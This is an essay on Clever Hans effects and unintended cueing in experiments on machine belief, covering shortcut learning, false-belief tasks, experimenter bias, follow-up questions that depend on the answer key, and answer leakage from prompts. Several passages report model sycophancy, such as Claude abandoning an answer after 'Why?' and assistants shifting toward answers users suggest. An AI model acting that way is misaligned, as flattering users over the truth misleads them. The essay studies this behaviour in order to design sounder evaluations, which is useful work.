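# Clever Hans effects and unintended cueing in experiments on machine belief

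## What a Clever Hans effect is, and what experiments on machine belief measure

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. His name now stands for an experimenter's mistake of crediting an animal, person or machine with an ability because it answers correctly, when it is following a hint that nobody meant to give. Hans's owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, showed him to the public daily, free of charge. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When a visitor asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten times, for 9/10. He also spelled words, gave calendar dates and indicated which note to drop from a dissonant chord. Strangers got correct answers from him while von Osten was away, so a secret arrangement between the two seemed unlikely. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the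 Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, spent two four-hour sessions looking for tricks and found none.

Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) reprints the statement. Its thirteen signers said that they had seen no intentional help and that, in their opinion, they could also rule out unintentional signals of the kinds then familiar. They took no position on whether Hans could think, and they asked for a proper investigation. Some later accounts describe the statement as an endorsement. Binz and Schulz, in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), write that sixteen academics of the Prussian Academy of Sciences certified that the horse could solve mathematical problems. Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran most of the experiments that followed the statement that autumn. By December the two men had found that Hans was watching his questioner, whose posture changed very slightly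 when the taps reached the right number.

### Cues, fraud and luck

A cue is anything in the test that points to the right answer without requiring the state or ability under test. A Clever Hans effect is success that comes from an unintended cue but that observers mistake for evidence of the ability under test. Hans had a remarkable ability to see movements that a professional animal trainer had missed, and observers mistook it for an ability to do arithmetic.

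A Clever Hans effect is different from fraud, although the two can look identical to an observer. In the same period, a Berlin variety theatre was showing a mare called Rosa, whose exhibitor stood upright while she tapped and bent forward when she was due to stop. Stumpf, who happened to be sitting at the side, saw the movement every time. Rosa and Hans were doing much the same thing, but Rosa's exhibitor was performing a trick, while von Osten sincerely believed in his horse. Evidence of honesty, which is most of what the thirteen men collected, therefore rules out fraud but not unintended cueing. Stumpf admitted afterwards that he had been expecting something like a nasal whisper, because he could not believe that a horse would notice movements too small for the circus manager to see.

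Luck is easier to rule out than cueing. A subject that guesses between two options has about one chance in a million of getting twenty in a row right, so a long enough run of correct answers rules out guessing. But a subject that follows a reliable cue will also get twenty in a row right, so more trials or a stricter significance level can't distinguish cue-following from the real ability. The experimenter has to change the test to do that.

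A badly designed test can also hide a real ability, and a tester who thinks only about Clever Hans is liable to conclude wrongly that the ability is absent. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early studies which concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object. The dogs had been following the container that the experimenters used to move the reward, and later studies with other methods suggest that dogs can track hidden objects. The paper's language model example is arithmetic on large numbers. A model reads text in chunks, which may split a long number at awkward places, and its arithmetic becomes much more accurate when researchers reduce that problem.

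### The horse pictures with a copyright tag

Machine learning researchers borrowed the phrase for programs that succeed by using a feature that happens to accompany the right answer. They also call such a feature a shortcut, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the two terms as equivalent. The best-known case also involves horses.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two programs that label photographs, one using an older technique called Fisher vectors and the other a deep neural network. They were almost equally good at finding horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 images, with average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector program and 81.6% for the network. The researchers then traced the classifications back through each program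 to find the pixels that contributed most. These pixels lay on the horse and rider for the network, but largely on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of the picture for the Fisher vector program.

About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. The researchers confirmed that the program used the tag by editing images. It no longer detected a horse when they removed the tag from a horse picture, and it did detect one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. The tag can't have been the only cue, since most horse pictures had none. In other images the program relied on hurdles and similar show-jumping scenery, or on the horse and rider themselves. The benchmark score didn't reveal the program's reliance on the tag because the test pictures carried the same tags as the training pictures.

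Similar cases keep appearing. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), an investigation of clinical speech datasets, discusses dementia detection from voice recordings, where the recording conditions alone can strongly indicate who is ill, regardless of what the patient says.

### What it would be for a language model to believe something

What a machine believes is harder to check than whether a photograph shows a horse. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a passage, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. The prompt is the text that the user or experimenter supplies. A chain of thought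 is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. The answer can depend on this reasoning because it becomes part of the model's input. Developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its replies, which, as Herrmann and Levinstein put it, makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear".

A held belief is something the model itself takes to be true, if it has beliefs at all, which is open to serious doubt. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a system can carry information about the world without believing anything, and that even a mind with beliefs has other states that represent the world. Beliefs differ from these other states because they are supposed to be true, so a false belief has failed as a belief.

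Researchers look for held beliefs in roughly three ways, and the easiest is to ask. To check a person's answer, an economist can offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which the person takes. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a model cannot collect the dollar and may not care about it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes how easy it is to catch a model asserting something and then contradicting it; if the model only ever talks, there is no obvious way to tell which statement expressed its belief. A coding agent is a better subject here because it also acts, and its actions may contradict what it says.

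Another approach gives up on any single answer and looks for consistency across many. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player has a secret role, and social science experiments with results to predict. They put 16 prompts about each case to each model. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision that ought to depend on how likely it was. Their hypothesis was that one number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers and acts as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j they assumed

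logit Pr(yes to j | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). The constants α_j and β_j fix where the model tips from no to yes and how sharply. The formula is deliberately rigid. If the link between z and the answers could take any shape, one number could encode any behaviour whatever, and a good fit would mean nothing. Here a higher z must always make "yes" more likely.

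Smolin and Wilder then estimated z from the probability answers alone and used it to predict the decisions, and did the same in reverse. They scored the predictions by how often the outcomes were ranked correctly, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weak models scored much lower. This is good evidence that something stable underlies a capable model's answers, but weaker evidence about what that something responds to, because all 16 prompts repeat the same description of the case, and a phrase in it could push every answer the same way. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

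They also had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each chain of thought. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was due to which chain of thought the model had written. An experimenter who questions a single run therefore learns about that run, and only partly about the model.

The remaining approach is to examine the model's internals. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as truth from these activations. Herrmann and Levinstein favour this approach because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but not to a person's. They would call an internal state belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent and uniform across topics, and that the model uses it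 to work out what to write.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Many experiments described as testing whether models "understand belief" instead measure attributed beliefs, which are what the model says another agent takes to be true. The usual test is a false-belief task, which tells a story in which a character lacks a fact the reader knows, then asks what the character thinks or will do. Psychologists devised these tasks to study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and know. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) wrote new stories for language models based on the two standard plots.

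The unexpected-transfer plot is often called the Sally–Anne test. In one of Kosinski's versions, John shuts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box, shuts it, and leaves as well. John comes home and wants the cat. The model then has to complete two sentences, each in a fresh session. One describes the cat jumping out of a container, and the correct word is "box", where the cat is. The other describes John looking for the cat, and the correct word is "basket", where he left it. The sentence about the cat tests whether the model has tracked the move, because a model that missed it would still complete the sentence about John correctly by accident, but would wrongly answer "basket" for the cat as well.

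In the unexpected-contents plot, a container holds something other than what its outside suggests. Kosinski's example is a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, does not open it, and reads the label. If the story then has Sam look inside, the model should write that she sees popcorn, but if she phones a friend to say what she has found without having looked, the model should write "chocolate". Ullman writes in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) that the participant must keep the true contents in mind while reasoning about someone who does not know them.

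A model that gets all four sentences right has shown only a little about its own beliefs, and only indirectly. The sentence about John calls for a word that is wrong about the cat, so the model's answer gives John's view rather than its own. Arguably, to answer in the intended way the model must also keep track of where the cat really is, and the other sentence does test that. But keeping track of what is true in a story is some way short of believing anything about the world.

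A model may also reach the right answer in an unintended way. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate this with the mirror test. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and gets credit for recognising itself if it touches its own forehead. An engineer could build a robot with a single rule, which is to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but nobody would learn anything about self-recognition in robots or in children. They argue that matching people's answers differs from computing the answers as people do, and that when researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models, some are often talking about the first and others about the second.

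Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, separated the two kinds of belief inside one model, Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers fed the model each version with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained probes to read from its activations whether the statement was true in the story and, separately, whether Noor would think it true. Probes could read what was true in the story from many parts of the network. They could read Noor's view from far fewer, though probes on a group in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. When asked directly, the model answered only about a third of comparable false-belief questions correctly. So a model can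 hold information about the facts while mostly failing to attribute beliefs, much as small children know where the cat is before they can say where John will look. Zhu and colleagues call the factual reading the model's own belief, which is generous for the reason already given about cats in stories.

### Where a cue can sit

Hans took his cue from the questioner's body language. In a language model study, the cue could come from the evaluator, the prompt, a familiar test item or the measuring instrument.

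A model that receives only text can't see an evaluator lean forward, but the evaluator still writes the follow-up questions, chooses which transcripts to report and rules on unclear answers, and may know the right answer while doing so. Kosinski prevented most of this influence by having a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write the stories, and by automatically grading answers whose first word matched the key. Irregular answers, such as "bullets" for "ammunition", were reviewed manually, and about 1% of them were accepted, so the reviewer's knowledge of the right answer can hardly have affected the results. It could affect them in a study where someone grades every answer by hand.

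The most obvious place for an unintended cue is the prompt. In the popcorn story, a model might write "chocolate" because Sam and the label appear in the same sentence, without taking account of what Sam knows. Kosinski used "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often so that word counts, at least, would not reveal the answer. Sometimes researchers can remove the suspect words and check whether the effect remains. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tested whether models share human illusions about the passage of time, did this with its passages. Most of the effects barely changed. One, which depends on familiarity, shrank but stayed well above chance. According to the paper, an effect that survives the edit cannot come from matching those words, but one that shrinks may have done so because the edit also weakened the story.

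Language models may already know the test items, a problem that did not arise with Hans. They learn from enormous quantities of text, including psychology papers, and have very likely encountered the Sally-Anne test. Changing the names and containers helps, but Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, doubt that this is enough, because a model could learn the pattern of the plot and fill in the new details. They want tasks built on radically different patterns. However, recognising a test does not necessarily change the answer. In the study of time illusions, 38.6% of one model's chains of thought mentioned psychological research or a named theory that the prompt had not asked for. Those chains led to the expected answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the rest.

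A probe for truth is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it can fail in the same way as the program that identified horses by their copyright tags. If the true sentences in its training set also differ from the false ones in some other respect, the probe may learn to detect that difference instead, and its accuracy on similar sentences will look just as good. Herrmann and Levinstein raise this worry about their own toy example, in which true and false statements form two separate clusters of activations. The gap between the clusters might represent truth or some other property. If it represents another property, the probe is following a cue even if the model is not, and a researcher who reads the probe's output as the model's belief makes the same mistake as von Osten.

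## Keeping the evaluator's knowledge out of the test

Hans usually failed when his questioner did not know the answer, which showed Pfungst that the horse was getting it from the questioner. Blinding guards against such cueing by keeping those who run or score a test from knowing the right answer, the condition (the version of the test that a particular subject gets) or the hypothesis. In a drug trial, for example, neither the doctor nor the patient knows who is taking the real pill.

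Blinding the evaluator is still worthwhile with a language model, because the evaluator chooses the follow-ups and judges unclear replies. Studies of rats and dogs show how much an evaluator's knowledge can affect the results, and how hard it is to work out afterwards at what point it did so.

### Rats with a false pedigree

Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The effect of experimenter bias on the performance of the albino rat*, described their study as the first systematic test of whether experimenters can obtain the data they expect. They gave twelve psychology students five laboratory rats each, all of the same strain. They told six students that their rats came from a line bred to be bright at mazes, and the other six that theirs would probably be poor at mazes for genetic reasons. Each student then taught the rats to run a maze. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968) reported in *Teacher Expectations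 for the Disadvantaged* that the "bright" rats did better from the outset, while the "dull" ones sometimes would not leave the starting position.

A second study used the same deception. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) reports that the supposedly bright rats learned better in both studies, with p-values of .01 and .02, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large in about 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 experiments. All the students wanted their rats to learn so that they could go on to the next exercise, so those with "dull" rats got the result they expected, not the one they wanted. When Rosenthal told one class about the deception, the students with "dull" rats found it interesting that he had fooled the others, but insisted that their own rat really was dull.

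The students' expectations probably affected the rats through handling. Students with "bright" rats said that they had handled them more, and more gently. Rosenthal offers this explanation tentatively, since it rests on the students' own reports. Cheating does not explain the result, because the cheating he knew of, such as prodding "dull" rats to get them moving, mostly worked against it. In his wider research, experimenters also made a few honest mistakes in recording and adding up, and the more biased experimenters tended to make more mistakes that favoured their hypothesis. An experimenter's expectation can therefore affect the recorded data as well as the subject's behaviour.

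Rosenthal found similar effects with human subjects. In three experiments, 30 experimenters had about 375 people rate faces in photographs from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Half the experimenters expected average ratings of about +5 and half expected about −5, but all of them read out the same instructions. In each experiment, every experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than any who expected low ratings. The ratings already differed on the first photograph, before an experimenter could have reacted to any answer. Tone of voice was probably enough to produce the effect, and being able to see the experimenter made it much stronger. Identical wording did not protect these subjects from cueing, but it gives much more protection when the subject is a language model that receives only the text.

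Rosenthal found that handing the test to uninformed assistants did not remove the bias. Fourteen experimenters tested 76 people on the photographs, and then each hired and trained two assistants, who were not told which ratings to expect. The assistants' results still leaned the same way as those of the experimenters who hired them, with a correlation of .67 between the size of an experimenter's bias and that of the assistants. Trying hard to be fair was not a reliable remedy either. Experimenters with a stronger incentive or more explicit instructions to bias their results tended to produce a small bias in the opposite direction, perhaps because they were resisting the pressure. Rosenthal's preferred solution, where the research allows it, was to automate the test so that neither experimenters nor assistants are involved.

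### Dogs, handlers and pieces of red paper

A detection dog and its handler resemble a language model and its interviewer more closely than the rats and students do, because the handler both influences the dog and reports what it did. The dog has learned to signal a scent by sitting, lying down or barking, and this signal, called an alert, is recorded only if the handler reports it.

Lisa Lit, a former handler, tested such teams with Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011). They recruited 18 teams from law-enforcement agencies and took them to a church that was new to all the dogs and handlers. According to UC Davis (2011), the researchers told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark the scent's location in two of them, but they had hidden no drugs or explosives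 in any room. One room had neither paper nor decoys, one had paper, one had decoys (sausages and tennis balls) to attract the dogs, and one had paper at the site of a decoy. Every team searched every room twice, for five minutes each time, for a total of 144 searches.

The handlers called 225 alerts, all of them false. Only 21 searches ended without an alert, according to AviationPros, a trade publication. The average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, but their locations did. AviationPros reports 32 alerts out of a possible 36 for paper alone, 30 for paper with a decoy and 17 for a decoy alone, apparently counting only alerts at the marked or baited spot. The paper, which meant something only to the handlers, therefore drew more alerts than the sausage used as a decoy.

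This is good evidence that handlers' beliefs affect where alerts occur, but weaker evidence about how many false alerts those beliefs cause. This is because the handlers had reason to expect scents in every room, including the unmarked ones, and no group searched the same rooms believing them to be empty.

Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, further object that odour may have lingered in the test rooms and that the study had no room free of it. To keep up the deception, an experimenter had carried bagged marijuana and gunpowder into all four rooms at the start of each testing day and briefly set the containers down by the door. Lit and her colleagues answered that no dog had alerted around the door. Stray odour might explain some of the 225 alerts, but hardly why they clustered at the paper.

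The other objection is harder to answer because the researchers did not film the searches. Observers who did not know what was in the rooms recorded where the handlers called alerts, but did not judge whether the dogs had really given them. A handler might have slowed down near the paper and so prompted the dog to sit, or might have called an alert when the dog had merely sniffed. Nobody can now tell how often each happened. Lit herself called for a repeat with video. In a language model study, a full transcript serves the same purpose as video and is much easier to keep.

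DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, filmed 59 teams, 20 professional and 39 from dog sports, as they searched three areas, the last of which contained no target scent. About half the handlers knew that there were exactly two targets in the three areas, and the rest did not know the number. Uninformed sport teams searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer than informed ones, and their dogs looked back at the handlers about three times as often. But informed and uninformed teams called false alerts at similar rates. In a second experiment, teams were about equally accurate whether a researcher who knew the scent's location watched them or faced the wall.

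These results show that an evaluator's knowledge does not always distort the outcome, although the test was not demanding. Handlers in both groups reported similar expectations of finding a scent in the last area, so the information may have barely changed their beliefs. The researcher who watched was also familiar with unintentional cueing, and the paper warns that a judge with a stronger interest in the outcome might still give cues.

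### How often animal researchers report blinding

In 2012 Gordon Burghardt and colleagues published a review of several hundred articles from five leading animal behaviour journals, in volumes between 1970 and 2010. They checked whether the articles reported scoring behaviour blind and having observers score it independently to see whether they agreed. Fewer than 10% reported these precautions, although textbooks had recommended both since the 1970s. Freeberg, Benson and Burghardt repeated the review for the 2020 volumes in *Minimizing observer bias in animal behavior studies revisited* (2024). Reporting had increased in all five journals, in some substantially, but still lagged behind *Infancy*, which publishes research on human babies that uses similar methods of observation. Some researchers may have worked blind without reporting it.

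Blinding appears to change results. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (2015) found that, among studies testing hypotheses in evolutionary biology, those without blinding reported effects 27% larger in the expected direction. The comparison is between different studies, so some of the gap may exist because researchers who work blind are also more careful in other ways. Similar comparisons in some other fields have found no difference.

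Researchers may not be the best judges of whether they need the precaution. In *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, a survey of scientists in that field, respondents generally worried more about bias in other people's work than in their own, and on average they were confident that they could run a fair test. Some may have been right, since some work blind or stay away from the animals during testing.

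### Who can be blind in a language model study

Anyone who reads a false-belief story knows the answer, whereas a doctor in a drug trial can't tell by looking at a pill whether it is the drug or a placebo. An interviewer who has read about John and the cat knows that John will look in the basket, even without an answer key. Researchers who want to blind people in a language model study therefore have to withhold something other than the key, and what they can withhold depends on the person's job.

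Item writers have to know the answers to their own items, but they don't have to know the hypothesis or which kinds of story the model has been getting wrong. Kosinski's research assistant worked this way. Rosenthal's experiment with assistants is a reason for some caution, because an employer's examples and comments on early drafts can reveal what the employer hopes to find. Publishing a written brief with the study at least lets readers check what the writer knew.

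A researcher who chooses the prompt can inflate a model's score without noticing. Suppose that a model is guessing on 20 two-option questions, and that the researcher tries 20 wordings of the prompt and reports the best result. Each wording has about a 6% chance of producing 14 or more correct answers by luck. If the guesses are independent, at least one wording will reach that score about 70% of the time, and the researcher will then report an accuracy of 70% or more for a model that was only guessing. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the wording on a separate set of questions and running it once on the test questions.

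An interviewer can be told the plot of a story but not which version the model has read (for example, whether Noor the barista saw the milk swap). The interviewer can then ask whatever seems useful without steering the model toward the right answer. A fixed script is simpler and removes the interviewer altogether.

The scorer can see only the model's reply and record whether it names the basket, the box, both or neither, leaving a program to compare this record with the key. Researchers should also remove the name of the model and the condition, and shuffle the replies so that their order gives no clues. The same precautions apply when the scorer is another language model, which could otherwise work out the expected answer from the story and read an ambiguous reply accordingly. Having two scorers helps to catch careless mistakes, but two who know the key and hope for the same result may make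 the same errors. DeChant and her colleagues had a coder who did not know their hypotheses re-score the videos for 10% of their participants, and agreement was high.

### Follow-ups that depend on the answer key

An evaluator-in-the-loop effect is a change in the result that occurs when an evaluator's knowledge of the right answer affects their follow-ups, selection or scoring. Follow-ups matter most in conversations with language models. Suppose an evaluator writes "Are you sure?" after a wrong answer, and the model reconsiders and gives the right one. After a right answer, the evaluator moves on to the next question. No single message contains a hint, and the exchange feels like ordinary, patient conversation.

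Suppose the model is guessing between two options, so that half its first answers are right, and that it changes its answer 60% of the time when challenged. If the evaluator challenges only the wrong answers, the model corrects 60% of them, which adds 30 percentage points and raises its score from 50% to 80%. If the evaluator challenges every answer, the model also abandons 60% of its right answers. This cancels the gain and leaves the score at 50%, as it should be for a model that is guessing.

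An evaluator who keeps challenging the remaining wrong answers inflates the score further, to 92% after a second round and about 97% after a third. A sceptical evaluator who questions only the right answers can bring the same model's score down to 20%.

Another model has some relevant knowledge. It also gets half its first answers right and changes 60% of its wrong answers when challenged, but it changes only 20% of its right ones.

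| What the evaluator does | Model that guesses | Model with some knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no follow-up | 50% | 50% |
| Challenges wrong answers only | 80% | 80% |
| Challenges every answer | 50% | 70% |
| Challenges right answers only | 20% | 40% |

Challenging only the wrong answers inflates the guesser's score, and it also makes the two models look identical. The algebra shows why. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *w* the chance that a challenge changes a wrong answer, and *r* the chance that it changes a right one. With two options, the final scores are

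challenging wrong answers only: a + (1 − a)w

challenging every answer: a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

The two models differ only in *r*, which does not appear in the first formula. If an evaluator never challenges right answers, they can't find out whether the model would have stood by them.

### Self-correction with and without the correct answers

Some published studies of self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answers, made this mistake. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some studies with impressive gains had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. They tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, both with and without using the correct answers in this way. The model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer and then answered again.

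On school arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the correct labels determining when to stop, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds without them. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, it rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the labels and fell to 41.8% without them.

Those multiple-choice questions had five options, so someone with the labels could have achieved most of the gain without the model's help. They could replace each wrong answer with a random choice from the other four options and, if that was also wrong, choose again from the remaining three. Two such attempts would find the right answer half the time, raising accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

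Challenging every answer is fairer because it keeps the evaluator's knowledge out of the follow-up, but the fall to 41.8% suggests that it can also hide a real ability. Asking a model to find problems with an answer implies that there are some, and when most of the first answers are right, changing answers can lower the score more than it can raise it. A study that challenges every answer should therefore report the first answers as well.

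These results no longer describe what models can do. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Gemini model to revise its solutions to competition mathematics problems without access to the correct answers during the test. Its accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second, whereas before this training it had fallen from 52.6% to 41.4%. Current reasoning models do much of their checking in the chain of thought, before they answer. Nobody with an answer key intervenes at that stage, so any correction there is the model's own and counts as part of its first answer.

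Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies planning, compared language models to Hans in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He argued that when a person keeps prompting a model until it produces a correct plan, the model may only be guessing while the person, who can recognize a correct plan, unintentionally steers it. Such feedback can still be useful in engineering, where it makes sense to let a model propose plans until one passes a reliable automated check. But the result then depends on both the model and the checker, so a test of what the model believes has to measure the model without the checker.

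### Half marks after "Why?"

A scoring rule can also give credit for what a model says after its first answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested several reasoning models and Anthropic's Claude with its reasoning switched off. They gave 2 points for a right answer with correct reasoning and 0 for incorrect reasoning. A model earned 1 point if its reasoning came close, or if it later said that its answer had been wrong and explained why. In the false-belief tasks, most reasoning models had already displayed their reasoning, so the researchers used that as the explanation. They asked a follow-up question, "Why?", to Claude and to a few models, such as GPT-5, whose reasoning was largely hidden.

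In one story, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label. He then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Claude, run without reasoning, answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, although he had packed it himself. When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude began its reply with "You're right to question this!", changed its answer to toys and received a point. The question contained no information about the right answer, but Claude evidently took it as a sign that something was wrong.

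This differs from the selective challenges in the table because the researchers chose which models to ask by how much reasoning they displayed, not by whether the answer was right. Their rule also gives 1 point for a change in either direction, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If "Why?" makes the guesser change 60% of its answers, each time with an acceptable explanation, its right first answers earn 1.4 points on average and its wrong ones 0.6. It therefore averages 1 point out of 2, the same as it would without the question.

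The model with some knowledge does gain from the question, averaging 1.2 points with it and 1 point without it at the rates used in the table. The rule therefore favours models that were asked "Why?" over equally good ones that were not. The version of Claude without reasoning had this advantage and still scored lower on altered false-belief stories, so the rule does not explain why reasoning appeared to help.

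De Haan and colleagues suggest that Claude could solve such problems but did not reliably find the right line of reasoning. They may be right, but the shoe-box exchange can't establish this, because a model that changes its answer whenever anyone questions it would have produced the same exchange. Stories that Claude got right the first time could help distinguish the two explanations. If Claude had the ability, it should mostly have kept those answers when asked "Why?" A score of 1 can also mean nearly correct reasoning, a recovery after a mistake, or a retreat from a right answer. Recording the first and second answers separately would distinguish these outcomes.

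### The edited interview with LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published an interview with LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, as evidence that it was sentient. Lemoine and a collaborator, who conducted the interview, had no answer key, but they did have a preferred answer. They combined several chat sessions into one interview and wrote in the introduction that they had edited some of their own prompts for readability but had never edited LaMDA's replies.

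Leaving the replies unedited was less of a safeguard than it sounds, because a reply's meaning depends on the message that prompted it. Rewriting the message can change what the reply appears to show. Early in the interview, Lemoine also told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Such suggestions are a separate problem, but knowing the wanted answer can also affect which sessions and passages an editor keeps.

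Choosing which conversations to publish can strongly bias the evidence without any dishonesty. If a model gives the hoped-for answer in 30% of conversations, someone who holds ten independent conversations has a 97% chance of getting it at least once. A published transcript of one of those successes would be accurate, but readers would have no way of knowing about the other conversations. LaMDA's replies therefore show that the model could fluently claim to be sentient in such a conversation. To learn how readily it made the opposite claim, someone would have had to ask the opposite questions and publish those sessions too.

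### Writing the conversation in advance

If researchers write every message to the model before the test begins, they can't choose follow-ups based on its answers. For John and the cat, the script might contain the story, a question about where John will look, and one follow-up: "Please check your answer and state it again." A program then sends that follow-up after every answer, right or wrong, from every model in the comparison.

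The first answer should be scored separately, so that later messages cannot change its score. For the second answer, a study should report how many right answers stayed right or became wrong, and how many wrong answers were corrected or stayed wrong. With 100 questions, the guesser in the table would on average keep 20 right answers, lose 30, correct 30 wrong answers and leave 20 uncorrected. The model with some knowledge would keep 40 right answers and lose 10, with the same results as the guesser on its wrong answers. These counts show the difference between the models, while a single final score might not. They also show when a follow-up does harm, as it did to GPT-3.5 on the common-sense questions.

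Scorers should then work blind, following rules for unclear answers that were written before anyone knew which model would benefit. They need such a rule, for example, for a reply that John will "look for the cat where it is". Where judgement is unavoidable, researchers can report the number of such cases and score them both ways to show how much the results depend on those judgements.

Publishing all the transcripts lets other people check the rest of the procedure. These should include abandoned sessions and rejected prompts, because readers need them to detect selection. The transcripts should contain the messages exactly as the model received them, along with any hidden instructions and the settings that affect randomness. A reader could then use a short program to check whether the challenges followed wrong answers more often than right ones.

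None of this helps if the script gives away the answer. Whoever wrote it knows where John will look and may have left a hint in the wording, which the program will repeat unchanged to every model.

### When conversation brings out a real ability

Some researchers will object that a rigid script makes a model look less capable than it is. A model may misread a question, answer too briefly or use a word in an unexpected sense, and a good interviewer notices this and helps, as teachers and doctors do when they ask follow-up questions. The objection is fair, because in the shoe-box story one short question was enough to get a better answer.

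A useful test of a follow-up is whether the evaluator could have written it, and decided to send it, without the answer key. Anyone could write "Are you sure?" without knowing the answer, but an evaluator who sends it only after wrong answers is using the key. If a reply names neither the basket nor the box, a program can ask the model to choose one, because detecting the omission doesn't require knowing which is correct. "Remember that John was at school when Mark moved the cat" fails the test because the evaluator had to work out the solution to know which fact to mention. Sending that reminder on every item would only give every model the same help.

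Researchers can still use free conversation if the interviewer doesn't know which version of the story the model was given. Half the conversations would use a story in which Noor saw the colleague swap the milk, and half would use one in which Noor missed it. If the model does better after the conversation than it did on its first answers, the interviewer's knowledge of the right answer can't be the reason. The model may reveal the version by retelling the story, so the interviewer should write down a guess about the version after each conversation. If the guesses were right more often than chance, the blinding would have failed during the conversations. Rosenthal thought this was the usual weakness of double-blind medical trials, in which doctors and patients learned too much from each other to stay blind.

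## Removing the answer from the prompt

Even an interviewer who does not know the answer can read out a prepared question such as "My teacher says John will look in the basket. Where do you think he will look?" The model can then answer "basket" without any information about John or the cat.

This is answer leakage, which means that the prompt contains material that gives away or favours the expected answer. The teacher's opinion is easy to spot. Other leaks can be seen only across a whole set of questions, because each question looks fair on its own.

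### How prompts leak answers

The teacher's opinion is a suggested answer, and language models are prone to sycophancy, or going along with whatever the user seems to think. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers users had suggested.

A leading question suggests the answer less openly. "You believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, don't you?" contains the statement that the model is supposed to supply, and it assumes that the model has beliefs. A "yes" could express a belief, but it could also be politeness or the usual reply to a question that ends in "don't you?" Lemoine made the same mistake when he asked LaMDA whether it wanted more people to know that it was sentient.

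Worked examples can also give away the answer. Researchers often put a few solved questions before the real one to show the model what format they want. Suppose a prompt begins: "Anna left her keys in the drawer. While she was out, Ben moved them to the shelf. Where will Anna look? (A) drawer (B) shelf. Answer: A." Two more solved stories follow, also with the answer A, and then comes the story about John, with the basket as option A. A model can continue the run of As without using anything in the stories. It could also choose the container mentioned first, because that is the answer in every solved example, and shuffling the letters would not remove this cue.

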